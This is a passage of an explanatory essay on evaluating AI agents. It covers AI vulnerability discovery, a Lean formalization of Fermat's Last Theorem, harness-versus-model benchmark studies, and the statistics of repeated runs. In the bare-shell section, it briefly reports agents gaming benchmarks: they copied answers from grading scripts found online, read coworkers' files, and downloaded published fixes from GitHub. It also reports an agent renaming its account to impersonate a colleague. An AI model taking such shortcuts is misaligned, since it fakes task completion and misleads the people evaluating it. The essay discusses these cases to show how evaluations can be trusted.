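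Memory is another possible source of hidden help. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so it can't have memorized those nine attacks in training. But it could search the web during the run, and somebody may have posted more about these public flaws than the official descriptions. A run without the search tool would have shown how much searching helped.

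### What AI systems have found since

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of partners because the model is skilled at finding security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a harness only slightly more elaborate than the 2024 one. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, started Anthropic's coding agent there, and gave it a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and either reported a flaw or concluded that there wasn't one.

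The harness did help with the search. Its loop, which a programmer wrote, started each agent on a different file in order of priority. The model set the priorities by rating in advance how likely each file was to contain a flaw. It also reviewed the finished reports and threw out the trivial ones. Separate software that detects memory errors confirmed many of the findings.

Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in this way, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Nobody had described these flaws before, so the model could not have been given a description or remembered one from training. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". But it needed many attempts. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found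 the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight.

They also report a comparison with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had found flaws in the Firefox browser. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working attacks twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. That is strong evidence that the newer model matters, at least for exploiting flaws that have already been found.

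In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort disputes how much the model matters for finding security flaws. Fort writes for AISLE, a competitor of Anthropic whose security system uses models from several developers. Fort took the function containing one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in the FreeBSD operating system, added an explanation of where its input came from, and sent it to eight small, cheap models in a single request without tools. All eight spotted the flaw. On the harder OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole problem and most did not. Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model, but adds that the experiment doesn't show small models discovering such flaws from start to finish.

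That last concession matters because picking one function out of an entire operating system is most of the search, and Fort had done it for the models. A reader then added a missing control by giving one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. A model that always reports a flaw would get a perfect score on a test that includes only vulnerable code. Fort reran six models three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the broken code every time. On the repaired code, only one model gave the right answer in all three runs, and three models reported a flaw in every run.

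Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, removed the hint in stages. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports on five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with eight runs per model on each of the same two flaws. When the models received the entire file, one run in 40 named the right function as its main finding for OpenBSD, and two in 40 did so for FreeBSD. The results looked far better when the models received only the faulty function, but they had no other function to name, so their explanations are a better test. For OpenBSD, four of the 40 runs explained all three parts of the fault, and one of those then said the code was safe.

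These were single questions, however, while Anthropic's agents could run the program and had about a thousand attempts at OpenBSD, so the misses don't prove that older models would never find the flaw. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that a simple system built on small models scanned whole codebases without being told where to look, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the new bugs it found. All of these companies sell something that their conclusions favour. Still, AISLE and Anthropic agree that a language model in a fairly plain harness can find real flaws that nobody has described to it, which was in doubt in 2024.

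People outside Anthropic have checked a good share of the results. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) described real flaws, though only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a rating that high. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

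The hard part for people is now patching the flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then, partly because many reports were recent and partly because the maintainers were overloaded. According to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, publicly disclosed flaws for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. That figure includes flaws that AI didn't find.

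### A proof that a computer checked

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version, which its Claude agents had written in 11 days that August. They wrote it in Lean, a language for stating mathematics so precisely that a program can verify every step.

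Lean and ping are both command-line tools, and the agents that use them look similar. In each, a model sends text to a program, reads the output and tries again. Comparing each agent with a fixed script shows the difference. A script that runs ping gets every number in Ptacek's report, but one that runs Lean on the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem gets an error because the proof is missing. Lean can fill in some routine steps automatically, but it can't write a proof of this size, so somebody had to supply one.

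Most of the difficult steps have a clear owner:

| Step | Who did it |
| --- | --- |
| Discovering the proof | Wiles, with Richard Taylor, building on Ribet, Mazur and others |
| Stating the goal in Lean | Anthropic's staff, in one line |
| Providing the mathematical groundwork in Lean | Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library, and to two earlier projects on the theorem |
| Keeping track of what remained to be proved | Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University |
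| Writing the intermediate statements and their proofs | Claude |
| Checking the proofs | Lean and two outside checkers |

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the goal, though they sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, such as getting Mazur's theorem done soon. The agents adapted 106 files from the earlier projects, with credit. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and has about 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate.

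The published mathematics was a very large hint. Wiles worked for a year just to repair a gap in his first version, and Claude didn't have to discover any of the repair. Anthropic describes the checking as the new part, not the mathematics. Nobody can now test Claude without the hint, because the proof and decades of commentary on it are in the model's training data. Published excerpts of Claude's reasoning show it drawing on them. In one, Claude tries to remember why the prime 5 needs special care in Wiles's argument, recalls some of the relevant results by number, and works out the reason for itself.

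But Claude could not have produced the proof by copying. Wiles's paper is 129 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work, most of which nobody had put into Lean. Proofs written for mathematicians skip the steps they find obvious, but Lean needs every step. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to put the proof into Lean, and people expected it to take years. Claude's agents also made their own mistakes and caught many of them. They usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's plan, and the second agent agreed and dropped the plan. There is still good evidence that Claude can turn a known and very difficult proof into one that a computer accepts, with almost no mathematical help from people.

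The harness deserves some of the credit too. Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Claude succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, which kept a map of the theorems and their dependencies so each agent could see what to prove next. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, says Prove2Me "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof. Tianyi Peng, whose group built the platform, is also an Anthropic researcher and directed the run. DAPLab's description is fair, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the platform wrote the mathematics.

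The result is believable because Lean checked the proof, since no one is going to read 13 million lines. But Lean can accept a false proof. On 9 September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short "proof" of the same theorem that Lean accepted because of a bug the security firm had found in every stable version up to 4.33.1. This is a good reason not to rely on one program's approval. Anthropic had also run its proof through two external checkers, one of which confirmed that Claude had proved the usual statement of the theorem and not an easier one with the same name. The proof is public, so other people can run it through a repaired version of Lean.

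## Try the same model in another harness

Claude's first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean failed, and it succeeded after a change in the software that coordinated its agents. A result like that depends on both the model and the harness. To learn how much each contributed, researchers have to run the same model in other harnesses and other models in the same harness. They have done this many times with coding agents, and their results look contradictory. In some comparisons, a model solved twice as many problems in one harness as in another. In others, changing the harness made no more difference than rerunning the same agent.

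### Two models in two harnesses

The smallest useful test runs two models in two harnesses on the same tasks. Suppose they solve this many tasks out of 100:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 72 |
| Model B | 50 | 51 |

If a leaderboard lists only model A in harness Y and model B in harness X, model A looks 22 percentage points better. When both models run in the same harness, model A leads by 10 points in X and 21 in Y. Switching from X to Y adds 12 points for model A and one for model B, so the harness's effect depends on the model.

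The test also needs a rerun of the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, because agents don't solve exactly the same tasks on every run. If model A scores 60 in harness X one day and 53 the next, a good part of harness Y's advantage over X could be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that almost all earlier comparisons ran each combination only once.

### Where the harness doubled the score

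*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a public leaderboard built from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. One benchmark is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which each model attempted in two harnesses. SWE-Agent is designed for repairing code and has its own commands for editing files. The "generalist" harness has the same general-purpose tools for every benchmark, and the model acts by writing Python.

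The leaderboard's page for the sample, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini from 54% to 6%. These are single runs on 50 tasks, but SWE-Agent scored higher in 11 of the paper's 12 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance. Sonnet's run also cost more in SWE-Agent, at $506 against $128 in the generalist harness, or about $15 and $7.50 for each solved task.

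On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, provided the models are about equally strong.

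They argue that the harness selects the text the model receives at each step of the loop. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't recover from one that never appears in its input, and these uncorrected mistakes build up over a long task.

To test this, they ran each of three models in each of three harnesses, twice, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness could not shorten a long conversation and had no retries. The improved harness had both features. The full harness also made the model check its work, looked for repeated actions and could go back to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

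| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model's score rises by 8.5 to 13 points across the harnesses, while the models are never more than 5 points apart within the same harness. Zhang and colleagues compare these differences using variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It averages 18.5 across harnesses and 2.4 across models, a ratio of 7.8.

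They don't claim that this ratio is universal, and it depends heavily on what they compared. They chose the three models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be very different. The gaps between the models are also small enough that a few more runs could change their order. The experiment shows that a harness can matter more than the choice among similar models, but not how often it does.

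Either way, the paper is right that anyone who publishes an agent's score should publish a "harness card" with it, listing the tools, the step and time limits, the rules for retrying and for shortening the conversation, the checks on the output, and the agent's permissions. Comparisons of models should then use one harness for all of them, or a grid like the one above. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the harnesses.

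In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data with cost included. When they predicted an agent's accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, adding the harness improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, two models ranked in the same order in a second harness only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

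Most of these comparisons use the generalist harness as the baseline, and the team acknowledges that the other harnesses would have looked even better against a weaker one. Most of the other harnesses also came with the benchmark they ran on, so their advantage may not carry over to other work.

### Where it mostly changed the bill

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* ("scaffold" is another word for harness), gave two models 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses, with nearly the same instructions in each. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap between harnesses was 8 points, which is at the edge of what chance could produce with 50 tasks.

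The harnesses differed far more in token use. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many, for a similar number of steps. Part of that gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted. Goose's figure works out to about 13,000 tokens per attempt, or fewer than 800 for each of about 18 steps, which is very little for a program that resends a growing conversation every time. Vats and Golev name such differences as one likely cause, although they consider the ratio robust.

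The harnesses also failed in different ways with both models. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution as finished, and OpenCode ran out of time. Two agents with the same score can therefore need different supervision.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and then ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 that remained. These are the percentages solved:

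| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Pi | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues also asked what explains the variation between solved and unsolved attempts. The task explains 32%, because some tasks are hard for every agent. The model explains 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is variation in how particular attempts at particular tasks went.

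The harness accounts for only 0.3% of the variance, but shares of variance are hard to interpret when almost every attempt succeeds. In terms of scores, a harness typically lands about 1.3 points from the average of the three, while a model lands nearly 4 points from the average of the models. The choice of harness still matters to anyone using Inkling, whose results in Pi and OpenCode differ by 7.5 points. Token use again depended on the combination of model and harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in Mini-SWE-Agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

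Liu and Han ran the most careful comparison, because they included reruns. They tested seven models with Claude Code, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, each harness scored highest with two models, and the seventh model had a tie for first place. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as running the same agent again. On the other 447 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model far more text at every step.

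They found exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because some of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, in two runs each. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models and three to four times as much for another.

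These results make small advertised gains hard to believe. One vendor claims that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model. Liu and Han calculate that even a test with 445 tasks would miss a gap of about 5 points one time in five.

### Why the studies disagree

The grids from Zhang and colleagues and from Dan and colleagues have the same shape, so the same formula works for both. Zhang and colleagues got a ratio of 7.8, but the formula gives about 0.2 for Dan and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro V2 scores, meaning the models varied more than four times as much as the harnesses. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses were compared. Dan and colleagues used three finished harnesses and included Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other two models. Without Inkling, the models and the harnesses each vary by less than a point.

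The harnesses in the studies with large gaps were often a poor fit for the task. The generalist harness had no special support for editing code, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately stripped down their minimal one. Sometimes the harness hardly worked. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Kapoor and colleagues read the logs from three of their benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or missing software.

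A harness also matters more when the model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited the model to about 20,000 tokens of context, which a coding agent can fill in a few steps. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation, and the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent stalled. The second version raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Dan and colleagues gave their models a million tokens, where this kind of help matters much less.

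Newer models may be less sensitive to the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, reports that scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the generalist harness halved the score of Sonnet 4.5, which was also a strong model, so a better model doesn't make up for every bad harness.

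Some of the narrowing comes from benchmarks having too few hard tasks, because two harnesses can't differ by much if both solve 97% of the tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in every run, whichever harness it used, and the weakest model solved 10 to 15.

Results were similar on a test where models scored well below the maximum. In *RIFT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to turn one photograph of a room into a 3D simulation with working doors and drawers. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.7 in OpenAI's own Codex, 43.8 in Claude Code and 42.5 in Mini-SWE-Agent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 in Claude Code, and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 18.0 there. Changing the harness moved a model's score by about 5 points at most, while changing the model inside Claude Code moved the score by up to 38. Opus 5.5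 ran only in Claude Code, so the study doesn't show how it would do elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic tunes Claude and Claude Code to suit each other, which would be a reason to test Opus 5.5 in other harnesses, though GPT-6 Astra did better in Claude Code than in Codex.

Among finished harnesses that suit the task, the choice usually affects cost more than success rate, but a harness that is broken, too restrictive or badly matched to the task can hide most of what a model can do. A failure in one harness is therefore weak evidence against a model, and trying a second harness is an easy way to check whether the first caused it.

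### A shell and nothing else

Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool is a command shell, through which the model can run any program on the machine. Most business agents instead get typed tools, which are separate functions with fixed arguments, such as the shop's `refund`. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, compared typed tools with Bash, the standard shell on most Linux machines, on office work. It used TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm with chat, file storage and simulated coworkers, and APEX-Agents, which consists of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law.

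| Benchmark and model | Tasks fully solved, typed tools | Tasks fully solved, shell | Tokens per task, typed tools | Tokens per task, shell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 24% | 51% | 945,000 | 264,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 25% | 48% | 465,000 | 377,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 24% | 30% | 397,000 | 215,000 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 23% | 28% | 328,000 | 176,000 |

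The median number of calls per task fell only slightly on TheAgentCompany, from 14 to about 13, but it fell from 13 to 7.5 on APEX-Agents. A shell call can do more, however, because it can contain several commands. The typical call on TheAgentCompany contained four, so the model could search a file, filter the result and save it in one step, without reading all the intermediate output.

Adding typed tools to the shell brought no measurable gain. Having the model write programs that could only call the typed tools used fewer tokens than calling them one at a time, but solved far fewer tasks than the shell on TheAgentCompany. TheAgentCompany doesn't come with typed tools, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 of them, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. In corporate law, where the difficulty lies mostly in the documents, all the setups scored about the same.

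For repairing code, a bare shell does at least as well as a more elaborate harness. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, scoring 97.0% in Mini-SWE-Agent, a bare-shell harness. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that better models will go on needing elaborate harnesses, at least for tasks of this length.

It also answers part of the complaint about thin wrappers. The shell gives the model strong tools, including search programs, Python and the project's own tests, but the model still has to decide which file contains the bug and how to repair it. A product that adds a large harness therefore has to justify it in some other way, such as lower cost, longer tasks or better control.

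A shell can also let an agent get the right answer without doing the work. While Mak and colleagues were developing their test, agents with a shell found the benchmark's grading scripts online and copied answers from them, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. The team blocked both routes before the final runs. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because, with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Someone should check what the agent could reach and read some of the traces before crediting a model with a result from a bare shell.

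Good results from a shell don't make it the right choice for every job. A shop could program its `refund` tool to reject any payment above the price of the order, but an agent with a shell and the password to the payment system could send any amount to anyone. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where a company can isolate the machine it runs on, and programs limited to an approved list of tools where security rules require such a list.

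## Work out what a few successful runs can prove

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a recording of one successful run shows only one of many possible results.

Differences between runs often start very small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with ten runs per task for each setup. In one task, the agent had to change part of Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs with the same model and harness were identical for the first 93 tokens, then the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run went on to search a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both ran at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token, but rounding errors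 and the way servers group requests can still change which token is most probable.

### When every run succeeds

Suppose an agent succeeds in all three runs that somebody watches. An agent that works half the time would do this one time in eight, so three successes can't rule out a success rate of one half. An agent that works one time in ten would do it one time in a thousand, so three successes are much stronger evidence against a rate that low.

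Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. An agent with success rate *p* succeeds *n* times in a row with probability *p*ⁿ, so the lowest rate that remains believable is the one where *p*ⁿ = 0.05:

```
lowest believable rate = 0.05^(1/n)
```

For three runs this is 0.37, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. The technical name is the one-sided 95% lower bound.

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
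| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Ptacek's two ping runs give a lower bound of 22% on GPT-5's success rate at choosing hosts to ping. This is the worst case that the runs allow. The true rate is almost certainly higher, but the evidence for that comes from elsewhere, such as GPT-5's results on other tasks. Laplace's rule gives a best guess by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so three successes in three runs become four in five, or 80%. The rule treats every success rate as equally likely before the runs.

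After more than about 30 runs without a failure, a shortcut puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/*n*. Medical researchers use it for side effects, so if none of 1,500 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 500. Researchers who want a different level of confidence can replace the 0.05 in the formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for early medical trials. At 80% confidence, three successes in three runs give a lower bound of 58% on the success rate.

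A single failure in 20 runs cuts the lower bound on the success rate from 86% to 78%, and raises the number of runs needed to show a 95% rate from 59 to 93. The usual textbook margin of error is zero whenever every run succeeds, so it is no help here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the textbook method, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is generally unreliable on small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends other methods that are just as easy to compute, such as the Wilson interval.

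The same arithmetic applies to failures. After three failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 63%. If a strong model fails all of many runs, Anthropic advises checking the task first, because the usual cause is a broken test.

### Twenty runs of one task

These bounds apply only to the task the agent ran. Twenty successful refunds for the same pair of headphones show little about whether the agent can handle a customer who wants to return half an order.

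Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out how much repeated runs help. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the uncertainty in the average success rate, measured as a variance, is

```
v/M + q/(M × N)
```

Here *v* is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and *q* is the average run-to-run variation within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Their simulation had 20 tasks with 20 runs each, and the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Treating the 400 runs as independent would give a standard error (the typical distance between a measured average and the true one) of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to about 2.5.

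Someone who wants to know how well an agent does on a type of work should use the available runs on different tasks. Repeating a task instead tests whether the agent gets it right every time.

### Ask how many attempts there were

The bounds also assume that the viewer knows about every run. If an agent succeeds one time in five, its maker can run it ten times and publish the best attempt. The chance that all ten runs fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the maker gets at least one good recording 89% of the time. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly produce one in ten runs. The better agent is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to produce a good recording, so the recording barely helps the viewer tell the two apart.

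If the maker had instead promised to publish the first attempt whatever happened, a success would be nearly five times as likely from the good agent as from the other. Three successes in a row, in an uncut recording that the maker promised in advance to publish, would be more than 100 times as likely (86% against 0.8%). "How many times did you try?" is therefore often the most useful question a viewer can ask.

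A maker can select successful runs without being dishonest. They may reword the request until it works and then start recording, without thinking of the earlier versions as failures. Selection can also happen when no single person picks out the successes. If a thousand people each try an agent once and it works 1% of the time, about ten will have something impressive to post, and few of the other 990 will post their failures.

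Published scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each setup, and the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged 23.9% in one harness, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a developer who published only the best run would overstate the average by 2.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a test needs about nine full runs of each agent to reliably detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 to detect one point. A single run of each is enough to detect ten points, so large gains on a benchmark are believable without much repetition.

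One success is enough to prove that a system can do something at all, provided that somebody can check the result and that the hard part wasn't done in advance. For example, the old security flaw that Anthropic found in OpenBSD with a model is real, however many other runs found nothing. The cost of a success should still include the failed attempts.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures keep these claims apart. For a single task on which an agent's success rate is *p*:

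| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | one run succeeds | *p* |
| pass@k | at least one of *k* runs succeeds | 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* |
| pass^k | all *k* runs succeed | *p*^*k* |

Researchers who test code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Someone generating code can run several attempts against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but a customer who asks for a refund gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same request expects the same treatment.

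Nobody knows *p* exactly, so Yao and colleagues also give a way to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on a task. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of those contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, but estimates made that way are slightly too high on average. The method needs at least *k* runs, so it can't estimate pass^20 from three runs.

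It also matters to work out the measure for each task before averaging. Two agents can both average 60% on a set of 100 tasks in different ways. Agent A might have a 60% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on the same 60 tasks and always fails on the other 40.

| | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 60% | almost 100% | 0.004% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

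Suppose agent A has a 60% chance of succeeding on each of 100 tasks, while agent B always succeeds on 60 of them and always fails on the other 40. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish them. Two runs per task can, because A would succeed twice on about 36 tasks and B on 60. A is the better choice for somebody who can easily retry and recognise a correct answer, while B is better for somebody who can learn which tasks to give it.

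Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 34.4% of tasks per run in one harness:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same chance on every task | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Always the same tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench experiments, solved about 61% of the shop tasks per run, and its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So part of its score came from tasks it could solve almost every time, and part from luck. Researchers at Princeton have since found a substantial gap between pass@k (at least one success in k runs) and pass^k in every model they tested.

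The measures can also show what kind of progress a model has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but its pass@20 barely changed. Training had mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, which is still an improvement for a company that runs each task once.

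### Ten steps at 95%

According to a well-known argument, agents can't do long tasks. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps of a task succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and all hundred steps of a longer one about 0.6%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the popular form of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to the tokens that a language model writes.

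The multiplication is correct for an agent whose steps are all equally risky, whose errors are independent, and which never repairs them. Agents do repair errors, as Willison's did when it guessed the wrong column name. If an agent that errs on 5% of steps repairs four in five of its errors, only 1% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance that a ten-step run avoids it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%.

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often this happens. They studied 1,403 errors that agents made in desktop programs and on websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on desktop tasks. On web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from 32.8%. Putting these rates into the formula, with 5% of steps going wrong, gives:

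| Errors repaired | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 0.6% |
| 32.8% | 71% | 3% |
| 65.9% | 84% | 18% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

Neither model is among the strongest now, so four in five may be realistic for a current one. But even when the agents recovered from every error the researchers identified, they completed only 60.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% when they recovered from none.

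The weakest assumption is that errors at different steps are independent, and dropping it can raise or lower the result. Suppose 5% of all steps are wrong, but they all fall in one run out of 20 because the agent misunderstood the request from the start. Then 95% of runs succeed, rather than the 60% calculated by assuming independence.

Correlated errors do the most harm when an agent tries to catch and fix its own mistakes. If it makes two independent checks that each catch four in five errors, only one error in 25 gets past both. But if it has misread the order number and uses the misread number in both checks, the second check adds nothing. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on tasks of increasing length. Success fell faster than the formula predicts, which they attribute to errors that persist from one step to the next, though longer tasks may also have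 harder steps. The drop varied greatly with the type of work. The average share of a task completed fell from 90% on the shortest software tasks to 44% on the longest, but only from 74% to 71% for document processing.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how one wrong belief can spoil everything after it. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, none of which was a new mistake given what the agent believed.

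Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any of the 95 runs removed the error. But a run in which an agent repaired its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the finding is better evidence about what failures look like than about how often agents recover.

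Some errors also can't be undone. An agent can rerun a failed search, but it can't unsend a payment. If one of the ten steps is a payment and the agent repairs four in five errors on the other nine, the chance of success is 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or 87%. That is slightly below 90%, but the payment now causes more than a third of the failures. Resetting the agent to an earlier point doesn't help and may lead it to pay twice. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

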